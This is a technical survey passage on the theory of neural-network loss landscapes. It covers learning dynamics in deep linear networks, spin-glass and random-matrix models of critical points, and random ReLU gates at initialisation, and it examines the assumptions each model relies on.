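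A ReLU breaks the argument at its first step. For squared error, $G = \sum_i e_i x_i^\top$, where $e_i$ is the error on example $i$. With a ReLU in the hidden layer, the condition for the last layer becomes

$$\sum_i e_i\, x_i^\top W_1^\top D(x_i) = 0 ,$$

where $D(x_i)$ is the diagonal matrix of gates. The gates differ between examples, so we can no longer take $W_1^\top$ out of the sum and cancel it. The errors can satisfy this equation without being optimal, and as the title of *Small nonlinearities in activation functions create bad local minima in neural networks* (2018) states, bad local minima do appear.

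### Learning one mode at a time

A good landscape does not tell us how long training takes or what the network learns first. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, answered both questions for a special class of starting weights. They replaced gradient descent with gradient flow, its limit for very small steps. If one unit of time is $1/\eta$ steps, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, a two-layer network follows

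$$\frac{dW_1}{dt} = W_2^\top E, \qquad \frac{dW_2}{dt} = E\,W_1^\top, \qquad E = YX^\top - W_2W_1XX^\top .$$

These equations contain products of three weights, and in general every weight influences every other. Two assumptions separate them.

The first is that the inputs are whitened, which means that $XX^\top$ is the identity. Only $YX^\top$, the correlation between inputs and targets, then matters. Its singular value decomposition is

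$$YX^\top = \sum_\alpha s_\alpha\, u_\alpha v_\alpha^\top .$$

Each term is a mode, which links an input pattern $v_\alpha$ to an output pattern $u_\alpha$ with strength $s_\alpha$. The input patterns are orthonormal, as are the output patterns.

The second assumption is that the initial weights are aligned with these modes:

$$W_1 = \sum_\alpha a_\alpha\, r_\alpha v_\alpha^\top, \qquad W_2 = \sum_\alpha b_\alpha\, u_\alpha r_\alpha^\top ,$$

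where the $r_\alpha$ are orthogonal directions of length 1 in the hidden layer. Each mode then has its own channel through the network. Multiplying out gives $E = \sum_\alpha (s_\alpha - a_\alpha b_\alpha)\,u_\alpha v_\alpha^\top$, and the weights stay aligned as they change. For each mode, only two numbers are left:

$$\frac{da}{dt} = b\,(s - ab), \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = a\,(s - ab) .$$

Both $a^2$ and $b^2$ change at the rate $2ab(s - ab)$, so their difference is constant. If $a$ and $b$ start out equal, they stay equal, and the learned strength $m = ab$ follows

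$$\frac{dm}{dt} = 2m(s - m), \qquad m(t) = \frac{s}{1 + (s/m_0 - 1)\,e^{-2st}} .$$

The strength of a mode follows an S-shaped curve, growing exponentially from its initial value $m_0$ and then levelling off at $s$. It reaches half of $s$ at time $\ln(s/m_0 - 1)/(2s)$, so the network learns strong modes first.

Suppose a task has two modes, of strengths 3 and 1, and both start at $m_0 = 10^{-6}$. The stronger mode is half learned at time 2.5 and the weaker one at 6.9. The table shows the loss minus its minimum, $\tfrac12(3 - m_1)^2 + \tfrac12(1 - m_2)^2$.

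| Time | Learned strength of mode 1 (target 3) | Learned strength of mode 2 (target 1) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 5.00 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 4.55 |
| 3 | 2.87 | 0.00 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 3.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 3.00 | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| 6 | 3.00 | 0.14 | 0.37 |
| 7 | 3.00 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 3.00 | 0.90 | 0.01 |

The loss drops by almost 90% between times 2 and 3, barely changes until time 5, and then drops again. On the plateau, the weights are near a saddle where the network has learned the first mode but not the second. A single matrix trained on the same task does not learn in stages. Its modes follow $dm/dt = s - m$, so if they start at zero, each covers the same fraction of the distance to its $s$ in the same time. Both models compute linear functions of the input, so the stages come from depth alone.

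With $L$ weight matrices that contribute equally to a mode, the equation becomes

$$\frac{dm}{dt} = L\,m^{2 - 2/L}\,(s - m) .$$

For $L = 3$ and the same $m_0 = 10^{-6}$, a mode of strength 1 takes about 100 units of time to reach half strength, compared with 6.9 for $L = 2$. The delay comes from the flat saddle at the origin, and it depends strongly on the initial weights. Saxe and colleagues trained linear networks with up to 98 hidden layers on MNIST from aligned weights, tuning the learning rate separately for each depth. The number of steps levelled off as the networks got deeper. It kept growing with depth when training started from the usual scaled random weights, but not when it started from random orthogonal matrices.

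Choosing aligned weights requires knowing the modes in advance, so they are an unusual starting point. But Saxe and colleagues found in simulations that linear networks starting from small random weights followed nearly the same curves. A tanh network with one hidden layer did too, on a task with 32 orthogonal inputs. They warned that this agreement probably depends on the task, and that their solutions should become inaccurate once a network enters its non-linear regime.

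This test is weak evidence about ReLU networks. Tanh is almost linear near zero, so a tanh network with small weights starts out as nearly a linear network. A ReLU has a kink at zero, and since $\max(0, ct) = c\max(0, t)$ for every positive $c$, shrinking the weights does not make it closer to linear.

The derivation also fails for a ReLU before we reach the assumption of aligned weights. The first layer's equation becomes

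$$\frac{dW_1}{dt} = \sum_i D(x_i)\,W_2^\top\,(y_i - f(x_i))\,x_i^\top .$$

Each example's term in the sum has its own gates, so the training data no longer appear only through $XX^\top$ and $YX^\top$. Whitening the inputs and decomposing $YX^\top$ therefore does not separate the equations. The gates also change as $W_1$ changes.

### What stays constant during training

The constant $a^2 - b^2$ is a special case of a law for whole matrices. In a two-layer linear network under gradient flow, $W_1W_1^\top$ and $W_2^\top W_2$ both change at the rate $W_2^\top E\,W_1^\top + W_1E^\top W_2$, so

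$$W_1W_1^\top - W_2^\top W_2$$

stays constant, whether or not the weights are aligned or the inputs whitened. Du, Hu and Lee (2018), in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*, prove the corresponding law for any two consecutive layers with no activation function between them, even if the rest of the network is non-linear.

If all the weights start small, the difference starts small and stays small, so neither layer can grow much larger than the other, and $a = b$ is a reasonable assumption. The symmetries would otherwise allow one layer to grow without limit while the next shrinks to compensate. Real gradient descent takes finite steps, so the law holds only approximately. For factoring a matrix into two, Du and colleagues prove that the difference remains small if the steps shrink fast enough.

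With a ReLU between the layers, only the diagonal part of the law still holds. For each hidden unit, the sum of its squared incoming weights minus the sum of its squared outgoing weights is constant. An off-diagonal entry, which compares two different units, can change whenever an example switches on one of them but not the other. For a hidden layer of 100 units, this leaves 100 constants instead of the 5,050 independent ones in the full symmetric matrix.

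A ReLU network has fewer symmetries than a linear one. We can multiply a unit's incoming weights by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number without changing the network's output, but we cannot mix units with an arbitrary matrix $Q$. The 100 remaining constants still keep the layers balanced, but they do not separate the dynamics into modes.

The larger symmetry of linear networks also limits what we can infer from their hidden layers. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, derive every set of weights that minimises the squared error in a two-layer linear network. They assume that the hidden layer is at least as wide as the input or the output, but make no assumptions about the data or the training method. They find that an optimal network can have almost any hidden representation. In one of their examples, the hidden representations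 of the training items form the outline of an elephant.

The similarities between hidden representations reflect the task if we also require the smallest possible weights. Braun and colleagues show that robustness to noise in the weights restricts the representations in this way, whereas robustness to noise in the inputs does not. They report that the same principles held in simulations of non-linear networks.

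### Exact results from 2026

Work on linear networks has since moved from the loss to the hidden representations. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, study a network whose inputs vary in two binary concepts, such as shape (square or circle) and colour (red or blue). They take the vector from the average hidden representation of circles to that of squares, once for red items and once for blue ones. Their measure of abstraction, $\alpha$, is the cosine of the angle between these two vectors. If $\alpha = 1$, the network represents shape by the same direction for both colours, and a classifier trained on the hidden layer to recognise red squares also tends to work on blue ones.

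Their solution makes three assumptions:

- The output layer is always optimal for the current hidden representation.
- The data are symmetric under swapping the two values of either concept.
- In deeper networks, all layers contribute equally to each mode.

With $H$ hidden layers, the last one ends up with

$$\operatorname{artanh}\alpha = \frac{1}{H+1}\operatorname{artanh}\alpha_x + \frac{H}{H+1}\operatorname{artanh}\alpha_y ,$$

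where $\alpha_x$ and $\alpha_y$ are the abstraction of the raw inputs and of the targets. If $\alpha_x = 0$ and $\alpha_y = 0.8$, one hidden layer gives $\alpha = 0.5$ and four give 0.71.

Yang and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on images of three-dimensional shapes and found the same qualitative trends. Deeper networks ended with higher abstraction, as did later layers within a network.

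They also extended the theory to infinitely wide non-linear networks with one hidden layer. Networks with the S-shaped error function (erf) came close to the linear result, but ReLU networks did not. When the targets are perfectly abstract ($\alpha_y = 1$), a linear network reaches $\alpha = 1$ whatever the inputs. For centred data in which both concepts are equally strong, the pre-activations of a ReLU network reach $\alpha = 1$ only if $\alpha_x \geq 0$, and their abstraction approaches −1 as $\alpha_x$ approaches −1. So in this setting, the linear model misses the effect of the inputs on ReLU networks.

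Yang and colleagues also prove that neither erf nor a ReLU can increase the magnitude of $\alpha$ between a layer's pre-activations and its outputs. They tested this on the language model Gemma 4 by replacing the activation function with the identity in the block just before the point of measurement. Abstraction rose for all 18 bilingual concepts they tried, and classifiers trained on the hidden representations became about one percentage point more accurate on average. This supports the theorem about activation functions but does not test the linear theory of training.

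Gawade, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed Form Depth-Width Law for Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks*, examine neural collapse, the tendency of a trained classifier to give nearly identical representations to examples of the same class. They measure it by the ratio of within-class to between-class variance. In their solution, every layer multiplies this ratio by the same factor, approximately $1 - r/N$, where $N$ is the width and $r$ depends on the data and the architecture. Together, $H$ hidden layers multiply the ratio by about $e^{-rH/N}$. At large width, $r$ itself depends on depth and width only through $H/N$, so doubling both depth and width leaves the amount of collapse unchanged.

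The law describes the most probable representations in a Bayesian network with Gaussian priors on the weights, not the path of gradient descent. It also requires the similarities between inputs to stay the same when we swap examples within a class or swap whole classes. Real datasets meet this condition only approximately.

Gawade and colleagues trained linear networks with a noisy form of gradient descent. The ratio fell more slowly than expected in the first layers, then at the expected rate. They also trained an erf network with three hidden layers. Its classes also collapsed from layer to layer, and more strongly in the later layers than they had calculated. That calculation used approximate equations for non-linear networks, so the result does not test the closed-form law. They did not test a ReLU network.

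Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026), in *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, calculate what a single gradient step does to the hidden layers. They assume infinitely wide layers, Gaussian initial weights and a scaling of the network under which its features can still change at infinite width. Let $K = X^\top X/D$ contain the similarities between the $n$ training inputs, each with $D$ coordinates, and let $y$ be the vector of targets. Before the step, every hidden layer has the similarity matrix $K$. After a step of size $\eta$, layer $\ell$ has

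$$K + \frac{\eta^2 d_\ell}{n^2}\,K y y^\top K, \qquad d_\ell = \frac{\ell(\ell+1)(2\ell+1)}{6} .$$

The added term has rank one and points towards the targets. It grows quickly with depth, since $d_\ell$ is 1 in the first layer, 5 in the second and 385 in the tenth.

To see whether these features improve predictions, Bhandarkar and Hanin use them in ridge regression, which shrinks its predictions to limit the effect of noise. The new features multiply the old predictions by a constant of at least 1, so they can only undo some of the shrinkage. For Gaussian inputs with more coordinates than there are examples, this lowers the test error if the inputs vary strongly in one direction, the targets depend on that direction and the noise is low enough. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, the new features never improve on the best ridge regression with the original features.

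Simulations of linear models matched these formulas, but Bhandarkar and Hanin did not test non-linear networks. They point out that Ba and colleagues found in 2022 that one gradient step can improve the predictions of a non-linear network with one hidden layer even when the inputs vary equally in all directions. The linear model's requirement that the inputs have a dominant direction therefore does not apply to non-linear networks in general.

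## Loss landscapes as spin glasses and random matrices

Averaging the gates leaves a deep linear network, which has no spurious local minima under squared error. Choromanska and colleagues averaged the same gates but found exponentially many local minima, all in a band just above the global minimum. Their result differs because, after averaging, they made further assumptions that turn the loss into the energy of a spherical spin glass, whose critical points mathematicians had recently learned to count.

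### From the averaged network to a spin glass

Let $H$ be the number of weight matrices, so the network has $H-1$ hidden layers. In the averaged output, each path contributes its input coordinate times the product of its $H$ weights. The earlier example, with 784 input pixels and three hidden layers of 1,000 units, has $H = 4$ and 784 billion paths.

Choromanska and colleagues first assume that every path has its own input, drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. In the real network, the billion paths that start at each of the 784 pixels all receive that pixel's value, so the assumption replaces 784 inputs with 784 billion.

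They then reduce the number of distinct weights, assuming that a network with the same connections but far fewer distinct weights would classify almost all examples the same way. They cite experiments in which up to 95% of a network's weights were redundant. They also assume that the distinct weights are spread evenly over the connections, so that every ordered product of $H$ weights occurs equally often. If $\Lambda$ is the $H$-th root of the number of paths, a network with $\Lambda$ distinct weights has exactly one path for each product. In the example, $\Lambda$ is about 941, whereas removing 95% of the real network's 2.8 million weights would still leave 139,000.

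To support this step, Choromanska and colleagues prove that if the reduced network disagrees with the original on a fraction $\epsilon$ of the examples, the correlation between their predicted classes is at least $(1-2\epsilon)/(1+2\epsilon)$, or 0.82 for $\epsilon = 0.05$. This result covers predictions but not critical points. Making weights share a value restricts the loss to a smaller space, and a point can be a local minimum in that space even if letting the shared weights differ slightly would lower the full loss.

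The weights must also lie on a sphere, so the sum of their squares is fixed. Without this constraint, multiplying all the weights by $c$ would multiply the output by $c^H$, and a loss linear in the output would have no minimum. Baskerville and colleagues consider the constraint easy to justify as a form of weight regularisation, the common practice of penalising large weights.

The last step makes the absolute error and the hinge loss linear in the averaged output $\hat Y$, through the choice of targets and the random switch described earlier. Depending on the label, the loss is then a constant minus or plus a multiple of $\hat Y$. Gaussian inputs are symmetric around zero, so $\hat Y$ and $-\hat Y$ have the same distribution, and Choromanska and colleagues use the plus sign in both cases. Without the constants, what remains is

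$$\mathcal{L}(w) = \frac{1}{\Lambda^{(H-1)/2}}\sum_{i_1,\dots,i_H=1}^{\Lambda} X_{i_1\dots i_H}\, w_{i_1}\cdots w_{i_H}, \qquad \frac{1}{\Lambda}\sum_{i=1}^{\Lambda} w_i^2 = 1,$$

where the $X_{i_1\dots i_H}$ are independent standard normal variables. This is the Hamiltonian, or energy function, of the $H$-spin spherical spin glass. In physics, the $w_i$ are the spins of a disordered magnet and the $X$'s are the random strengths of their interactions.

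Kawaguchi's objection that the targets no longer appear in the loss applies here. Choromanska and colleagues themselves state that the label is absorbed into a constant for the absolute error and drops out for the hinge loss. Shuffling the labels would not change the distribution of the landscape, so the model has the same number of minima at the same heights for a learnable task as for pure noise.

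### Counting critical points with random matrices

In one dimension, we can count the critical points of a smooth function $f$ by integrating $|f''(x)|$ times a delta function, an infinitely narrow spike, at $f'(x) = 0$. Each zero of $f'$ contributes $1/|f''|$ through the spike, so its total contribution is exactly 1. For a random function, taking the mean gives the Kac–Rice formula,

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{number of critical points}] = \int \mathbb{E}\big[\,|f''(x)| \;\big|\; f'(x) = 0\,\big]\; p_x(0)\, dx ,$$

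where $p_x$ is the probability density of $f'(x)$. In higher dimensions, the determinant of the Hessian takes the place of $f''$. To count only critical points of a certain energy and index, we include only those in the expectation.

Auffinger, Ben Arous and Černý applied this formula to the spherical spin glass in *Random Matrices and complexity of Spin Glasses* (2010). The covariance of the energies at two points $w$ and $w'$ is $\Lambda\,(w\cdot w'/\Lambda)^H$, which depends only on the angle between them. All points on the sphere are therefore statistically alike, so studying the Hessian at one of them is enough.

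They found that at a point with energy $\Lambda u$, the Hessian has the distribution of a random symmetric matrix minus $Hu$ times the identity. The random matrix belongs to the Gaussian orthogonal ensemble (GOE). Its entries are independent Gaussians apart from the symmetry, and those on the diagonal have twice the variance of the others. For large $\Lambda$, the eigenvalues of the Hessian follow a semicircle that extends from

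$$-Hu - 2\sqrt{H(H-1)} \qquad\text{to}\qquad -Hu + 2\sqrt{H(H-1)} .$$

Lowering the energy moves the whole semicircle to the right. Its left end passes zero at $u = -E_\infty$, where

$$E_\infty = 2\sqrt{\frac{H-1}{H}} .$$

For $H = 3$, the threshold $E_\infty$ is about 1.633. A random point on the sphere has an energy per dimension $u$ close to 0, where half of the Hessian's eigenvalues are negative. At $u = -1$, the semicircle runs from −1.9 to 7.9 and about 14% of the eigenvalues are negative. The semicircle contains no negative eigenvalues only when $u$ is below −1.633.

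To turn this into a count, we still need the mean of the determinant, which is a product of the distances $|\lambda_i - x|$ between the eigenvalues and a shifting point $x$. The same distances appear in the formula for the joint density of GOE eigenvalues. Auffinger and colleagues could therefore treat $x$ as one more eigenvalue of a slightly larger matrix. If $\lambda_k$ is the $(k+1)$-th smallest eigenvalue of a $\Lambda\times\Lambda$ GOE matrix, scaled so that its semicircle runs from $-\sqrt2$ to $\sqrt2$, the mean number of critical points with index $k$ and energy below $\Lambda u$ is exactly

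$$2\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{H}}\,(H-1)^{\Lambda/2}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[e^{-\Lambda\frac{H-2}{2H}\lambda_k^2}\;\mathbf{1}\Big\{\lambda_k < u\sqrt{\tfrac{H}{2(H-1)}}\Big\}\Big],$$

where the last factor is 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. Counting critical points thus becomes a question about the smallest eigenvalues of one random matrix.

### The band of local minima

For large $\Lambda$, this mean grows or shrinks like $e^{\Lambda\Theta_k(u)}$. Below the threshold,

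$$\Theta_k(u) = \tfrac12\log(H-1) - \frac{H-2}{4(H-1)}\,u^2 - (k+1)\,I(u), \qquad I(u) = \frac{2}{E_\infty^2}\int_u^{-E_\infty}\!\sqrt{z^2 - E_\infty^2}\;dz .$$

The term $(k+1)I(u)$ is the price of pulling $k+1$ eigenvalues out of the semicircle. A higher index costs more, so saddles become rare sooner than minima as the energy falls. Let $-E_k$ be the energy per dimension at which $\Theta_k$ reaches zero. Below it, critical points of index $k$ or higher are exponentially unlikely. Solving $\Theta_k = 0$ for $H = 3$ gives the following layers:

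| Energy per dimension, $u$ | Critical points for $H = 3$ and large $\Lambda$ |
|---|---|
| Below −1.657 | None |
| −1.657 to −1.653 | Local minima only |
| −1.653 to −1.650 | Local minima and saddles of index 1 |
| −1.650 to −1.633 | Saddles of index 2, 3 and so on appear one after another |
| Above −1.633 | Only saddles whose index grows with $\Lambda$ |

All the local minima lie within 1.5% of the way from the global minimum up to a random starting point. Choromanska and colleagues take this as a reason why large networks reach similar losses from different starting weights. But the band of minima widens with depth, and for $H = 20$ it runs from −2.34 to −1.95, which is 17% of the way.

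With $H = 3$ and $\Lambda = 1000$, the mean number of critical points of all kinds is about $3\times 10^{152}$. Minima are much rarer, and their number grows like $e^{0.0132\Lambda}$, a factor of about 560,000 at this size.

These are means, which a few unusual draws of the $X$'s could dominate. Auffinger and colleagues could therefore use them to rule out critical points, but not to prove that a typical landscape has as many as the mean suggests. Subag (2015) proved this for $H \geq 3$ in *The complexity of spherical p-spin models*. He calculated the mean of the squared number of critical points and showed that, at energies in the band, the actual number divided by its mean tends to 1. Auffinger and Gold (2020), in *The number of saddles of the spherical p-spin model*, obtained a weaker result for saddles of a fixed index, in which the mean of the square grows at twice the rate of the mean.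 Both results assume Gaussian $X$'s. *Universality of Annealed Complexity in the Spherical Pure $p$-Spin Model* (2026) studies whether the growth rate of the mean stays the same for non-Gaussian $X$'s, which matters here because real inputs are not Gaussian.

The mathematics of the spin glass is therefore sound, but it describes which critical points exist without showing which ones an algorithm finds. Choromanska and colleagues only conjecture that gradient descent ends in the band. They argue that it gets past the saddles with many descending directions, then gets stuck near the threshold because the barriers between minima grow with $\Lambda$ and take exponentially long to cross. Baskerville and colleagues point to some evidence that the large-$\Lambda$ properties of the landscape are irrelevant to algorithms that run for less than exponential time.

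### What the experiments tested

Choromanska and colleagues compared simulated spin glasses with trained networks. For each dimension $\Lambda$ they tested, from 25 to 500, they ran stochastic gradient descent on the spin glass from 1,000 random starting points. They also shrank the MNIST digits to 10 by 10 pixels and trained networks with one hidden layer of 25, 50, 100, 250 or 500 units, with 1,000 networks at each width. Each network started from different random weights and trained for 200 passes through the data.

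To compare final losses across sizes, they divided the spin-glass losses by $\Lambda$, as the theory requires, and the network losses by a curve fitted to the mean loss at each width. In both cases the distribution narrowed as the size increased. Small spin glasses often ended in poor local minima, while large ones ended close to $-E_\infty$. The network losses were test losses, although the theory concerns the training loss.

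To check that the networks had not stopped at high saddles, the team computed all the eigenvalues of the Hessian at the solutions for 10, 25, 50 and 100 hidden units, setting those smaller than 0.001 in magnitude to zero. Each solution was either a minimum or a saddle where around 1% of the eigenvalues were negative. This rules out saddles where a large share of directions descend, but 1% is not a small index in the sense of the theorem. With 25 hidden units, the first layer alone has 2,500 weights, so 1% means at least 25 descending directions.

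The networks also had the wrong depth for testing the main claim. They had one hidden layer and therefore two weight matrices, so $H = 2$ and the growth rate $\tfrac12\log(H-1)$ is zero. As Auffinger and colleagues note, the energy is then a quadratic form, whose critical points on the sphere are the eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix. There are exactly $2\Lambda$ critical points, two for each eigenvalue. Only the two opposite points for the smallest eigenvalue are minima, and both are global. The band also has zero width, since $E_0$ and $E_\infty$ both equal $\sqrt2$.

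The narrowing of the MNIST losses is therefore not evidence for exponentially many minima in a layered band, because the theory does not predict that structure for these networks. Choromanska and colleagues do not state $H$ for the simulated spin glasses, but it must have been at least 3 if some runs ended in poor local minima. In that case, the experiment compared networks with a model of a different depth. A similar narrowing could also occur simply because quantities that average over many random parts usually vary less as the number of parts grows.

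The team also measured how closely the final training loss tracked the test loss across the 1,000 runs at each width.

| Hidden units | 25 | 50 | 100 | 250 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of training and test loss | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.41 |

They conclude that looking for the lowest possible training loss is of little use in large networks. In their experiments, small differences in training loss among solutions found by gradient descent did matter less at larger widths. But the correlation between training and test loss would fall even if the relation between them stayed the same. If the test loss equals the training loss plus noise of a fixed size, a narrower spread of training losses lowers the correlation. The runs also did not identify the global minimum, so they do not show that reaching it would cause overfitting.

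### Other activation functions, including none

Baskerville and colleagues asked whether the result depends on the ReLU. Their version uses a piecewise-linear activation function and chooses among its pieces $\alpha_i t + \beta_i$ at random. The slopes $\alpha_i$ only change the constant in front of the spin glass. The intercepts $\beta_i$ add terms for paths that start at a hidden layer instead of at an input. These terms contain no random input, so they form a fixed polynomial in the weights.

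At a given energy, the Hessian is now a shifted GOE matrix plus a fixed matrix of rank two. The rank-two matrix does not change the limiting semicircle distribution of the eigenvalues, so the total number of critical points grows at the same exponential rate as before. For a given index, Baskerville and colleagues proved a slightly weaker result in which neighbouring indices are counted together. The activation function affects only the factor in front of the exponential.

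They saw this as both a strength and a weakness. The original conclusion was not specific to the ReLU, but a theory that barely depends on the activation function leaves out a choice that can strongly affect training in practice.

The weakness is plainer when the activation is the identity function, which is also piecewise linear, with a single piece. The network is then a deep linear network and every path gate equals 1, so the assumptions about the gates hold exactly. The rest of the derivation still leads to the same spin glass, with exponentially many local minima for $H \geq 3$. But we can work out the true landscape for the same loss and constraint.

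When the loss is the output $W_H\cdots W_1x$ and the sum of the squared weights is fixed, every critical point is a global minimum, a global maximum or a saddle. If the output at the point is non-zero, the gradient condition forces every matrix to have rank one and the same norm, with the output direction of each matrix aligned with the input direction of the next. The output then has the largest magnitude the constraint allows, so the point is a global minimum or maximum. If the output is zero, the point is a saddle. The output is linear in each single weight, so its average over a small cube around the point is also zero, and it must take both signs nearby. Adding more training examples only replaces $x$ with a signed sum of the inputs.

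The linear network itself thus has no spurious minima under this loss, but the spin glass derived from it has exponentially many. The extra minima come from giving each path its own input and letting the connections share weights, not from the ReLU. We therefore cannot use the spin glass to determine whether the minima of a ReLU network are numerous or close together.

### A random-matrix model of the Hessian

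Pennington and Bahri (2017), in *Geometry of Neural Network Loss Surfaces via Random Matrix Theory*, kept the squared error and the targets and modelled the Hessian directly. For $m$ examples with errors $e_i$, the Hessian of the loss $\frac{1}{2m}\sum_i e_i^2$ is

$$\frac1m\sum_i \nabla f(x_i)\,\nabla f(x_i)^\top + \frac1m\sum_i e_i\,\nabla^2 f(x_i) .$$

The first part has no negative eigenvalues. The second can have eigenvalues of either sign, and it shrinks as the errors shrink. At low loss the first part dominates, so we expect critical points there to be minima.

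To make this quantitative, Pennington and Bahri assume that the data and the weights are independent and normally distributed. They replace the first part with a Wishart matrix, which has the form $J^\top J$ for a matrix $J$ of independent Gaussian entries. They replace the second with a Wigner matrix, which is symmetric with independent entries. They also assume that the two matrices are free, which roughly means that their eigenvectors point in unrelated directions. They can then compute the spectrum of the sum from the spectra of the two matrices.

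These assumptions conflict with the definition of a critical point, where the gradient $\frac1m\sum_i e_i\nabla f(x_i)$ is zero. The errors in the second part therefore depend on the gradients in the first. In a ReLU network, both parts also contain the same inputs and gates.

In the model, all critical points below a certain loss are minima. Just above this threshold, the fraction of negative eigenvalues grows as the 3/2 power of the distance from it. Pennington and Bahri report that simulations support the 3/2 power for critical points of small index.

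The exponent is weak evidence for the particular assumptions, however. The density of many random-matrix spectra rises like a square root from its lower end. If that end lies a small distance $d$ below zero, the fraction of negative eigenvalues is proportional to

$$\int_0^d \sqrt{t}\,dt = \tfrac23\, d^{3/2} .$$

Any model with such an edge gives the same power if the edge moves steadily with the loss. The spin glass also gives this power just above $-E_\infty$, even though it has no targets.

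Pennington and Bahri also trained networks to memorise data and found that the final loss was close to $\tfrac12(1-\phi)^2$, where $\phi$ is the ratio of parameters to examples. They left the explanation of this formula as an open problem.

### Which statistics of real Hessians look random

The spin glass model and Pennington and Bahri's model both derive the index from the overall shape of the Hessian's spectrum, which we can compare with the spectra of real networks. *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks* (Sagun, Evci and colleagues, 2017) found that real spectra consist of a bulk centred near zero and some outliers far from the bulk. A shifted semicircle does not have this form, and neither does the Marchenko–Pastur distribution, which is the spectrum of a large Wishart matrix.

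The rescaling symmetry of ReLU units explains some of the Hessian's zero eigenvalues. Without the spherical constraint, critical points form continuous families, and each active unit contributes a direction with zero curvature.

Baskerville, Granziol and Keating (2021), in *Appearance of random matrix theory in deep learning*, separated the overall density of Hessian eigenvalues from their local statistics, which describe the gaps between neighbouring eigenvalues. They chose models small enough to compute every eigenvalue, with Hessians of up to 20,060 rows. The models included fully connected networks and logistic regression on MNIST, a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 (colour photographs) and a network that predicted bicycle rentals from 13 features.

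The overall densities did not match a semicircle. The gaps did match the GOE. After rescaling so that the mean gap is 1, the gap $s$ between neighbouring GOE eigenvalues has almost exactly the density

$$\frac{\pi s}{2}\,e^{-\pi s^2/4} .$$

This density is zero at $s = 0$, so the eigenvalues repel one another. The probability of a gap smaller than a tenth of the mean is 0.8%, compared with 9.5% for independently placed eigenvalues. The match held for trained and untrained networks, and for training and test data. It required leaving out eigenvalues that were zero to within machine precision, which made up 29% to 40% of the spectrum in the largest network.

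Agreement in local statistics is weak evidence for the assumptions behind either landscape model, because very different random matrices share the same gap statistics. Baskerville, Granziol and Keating showed this with Hessians of random Gaussian functions. When they varied the covariance, or added outliers and zero eigenvalues, the overall density changed but the local statistics did not. The threshold $E_\infty$, the layered band and the 3/2 power all depend on where the spectrum ends relative to zero, which gap statistics do not measure.

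They recommend that models of the loss surface assume GOE statistics only at the local scale. Baskerville, Keating and colleagues (2022) did this in *Universal characteristics of deep neural network loss surfaces from random matrix theory*, deriving practical implications for neural networks from local statistics without relying on the semicircle law.

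## Random gates at initialisation: exact for one input, wrong for two

The reductions of a ReLU network to a deep linear network and to a spin glass both assume that its gates switch on and off at random, independently of the weights. This is false for fixed weights, but before training the weights are random. For a single input, the output of the untrained network then has exactly the same distribution as the output of a linear network in which an independent coin flip switches each hidden unit on or off.

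### The masked linear network

Proposition 5.2 in Hanin's part of the *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width* states this result. The weights must be independent and symmetric around zero, with a continuous distribution so that ties at zero do not occur. For a fixed non-zero input $x$,

$$W_L D_{L-1}(x) W_{L-1}\cdots D_1(x)W_1x \;\overset{d}{=}\; W_L M_{L-1} W_{L-1}\cdots M_1W_1x .$$

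Each $M_\ell$ is a diagonal matrix whose diagonal entries, the masks, are 0 or 1 with probability ½ each, independently of one another and of the weights. The symbol $\overset{d}{=}$ means that the two sides have the same distribution, though they may differ for any particular weights.

The proof goes through the network one layer at a time:

1. Let $t_i$ be the pre-activation of unit $i$ in the first hidden layer. The unit's incoming weights are as likely as the same weights with all their signs reversed. The sign of $t_i$ is therefore a fair coin flip that does not depend on $|t_i|$ or on the other units.
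2. The ReLU unit outputs $|t_i|$ half of the time and 0 otherwise. The masked unit outputs $t_i$ half of the time and 0 otherwise. The only difference is that the masked output can be negative.
3. The next matrix multiplies this output by the unit's outgoing weights, which are also symmetric, so an extra random sign does not change the distribution of the result.
4. The pre-activations of the second layer therefore have the same distribution in both networks, and the argument repeats up to the output.

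If all the units in a layer are off, the later pre-activations are zero, so the later gates are not coin flips. But both networks then output zero.

In the small network from earlier, the pre-activations at the input (2, 1) are 1 and 4, and the output is 2·1 + 3·4 = 14. Reversing the signs of the weights into the first unit, the second or both changes the output to 12, 2 or 0 respectively. Masking the same units in the linear network, with its weights unchanged, gives exactly the same outputs.

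Hanin and Nica (2018), in *Products of Many Large Random Matrices and Gradients in Deep Neural Networks*, prove a version for the input-output Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs. They also allow random biases that are symmetric around zero. In the proof, they give each unit's incoming weights a random sign and show that, whatever the weights, every pattern of gates is equally likely. The result covers the Jacobian's effect on any number of directions at once, but only at one input.

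### Why this does not justify gate averaging

The four outputs above, 14, 12, 2 and 0, have a mean of 7, which is what gate averaging gives with $\rho = \tfrac12$. But each comes from a different weight matrix. With the original weights, the network always outputs 14. If we average over all the random weights, the mean output is zero for every input, because flipping the signs in the last matrix flips the sign of the output.

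Nitta nevertheless tries to derive Kawaguchi's assumptions from random weights. The proposed "even initialisation" draws each weight from a symmetric distribution on $[-1/n, 1/n]$, where $n$ is the number of units in the preceding layer. With weights drawn this way, a path through $H$ hidden layers is on with probability $2^{-H}$, as A1p-m requires. Nitta then fixes the weights on the path and shows that, in wide networks, the probability is still approximately $2^{-H}$. Nitta combines this result with Kawaguchi's Corollary 3.2 to conclude that the initial loss landscape has no poor local minima.

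This conclusion does not follow. After we fix the weights on one path, its gate is still random only because the other weights into the path's units are random. The loss depends on all the weights, and fixing all of them leaves nothing random.

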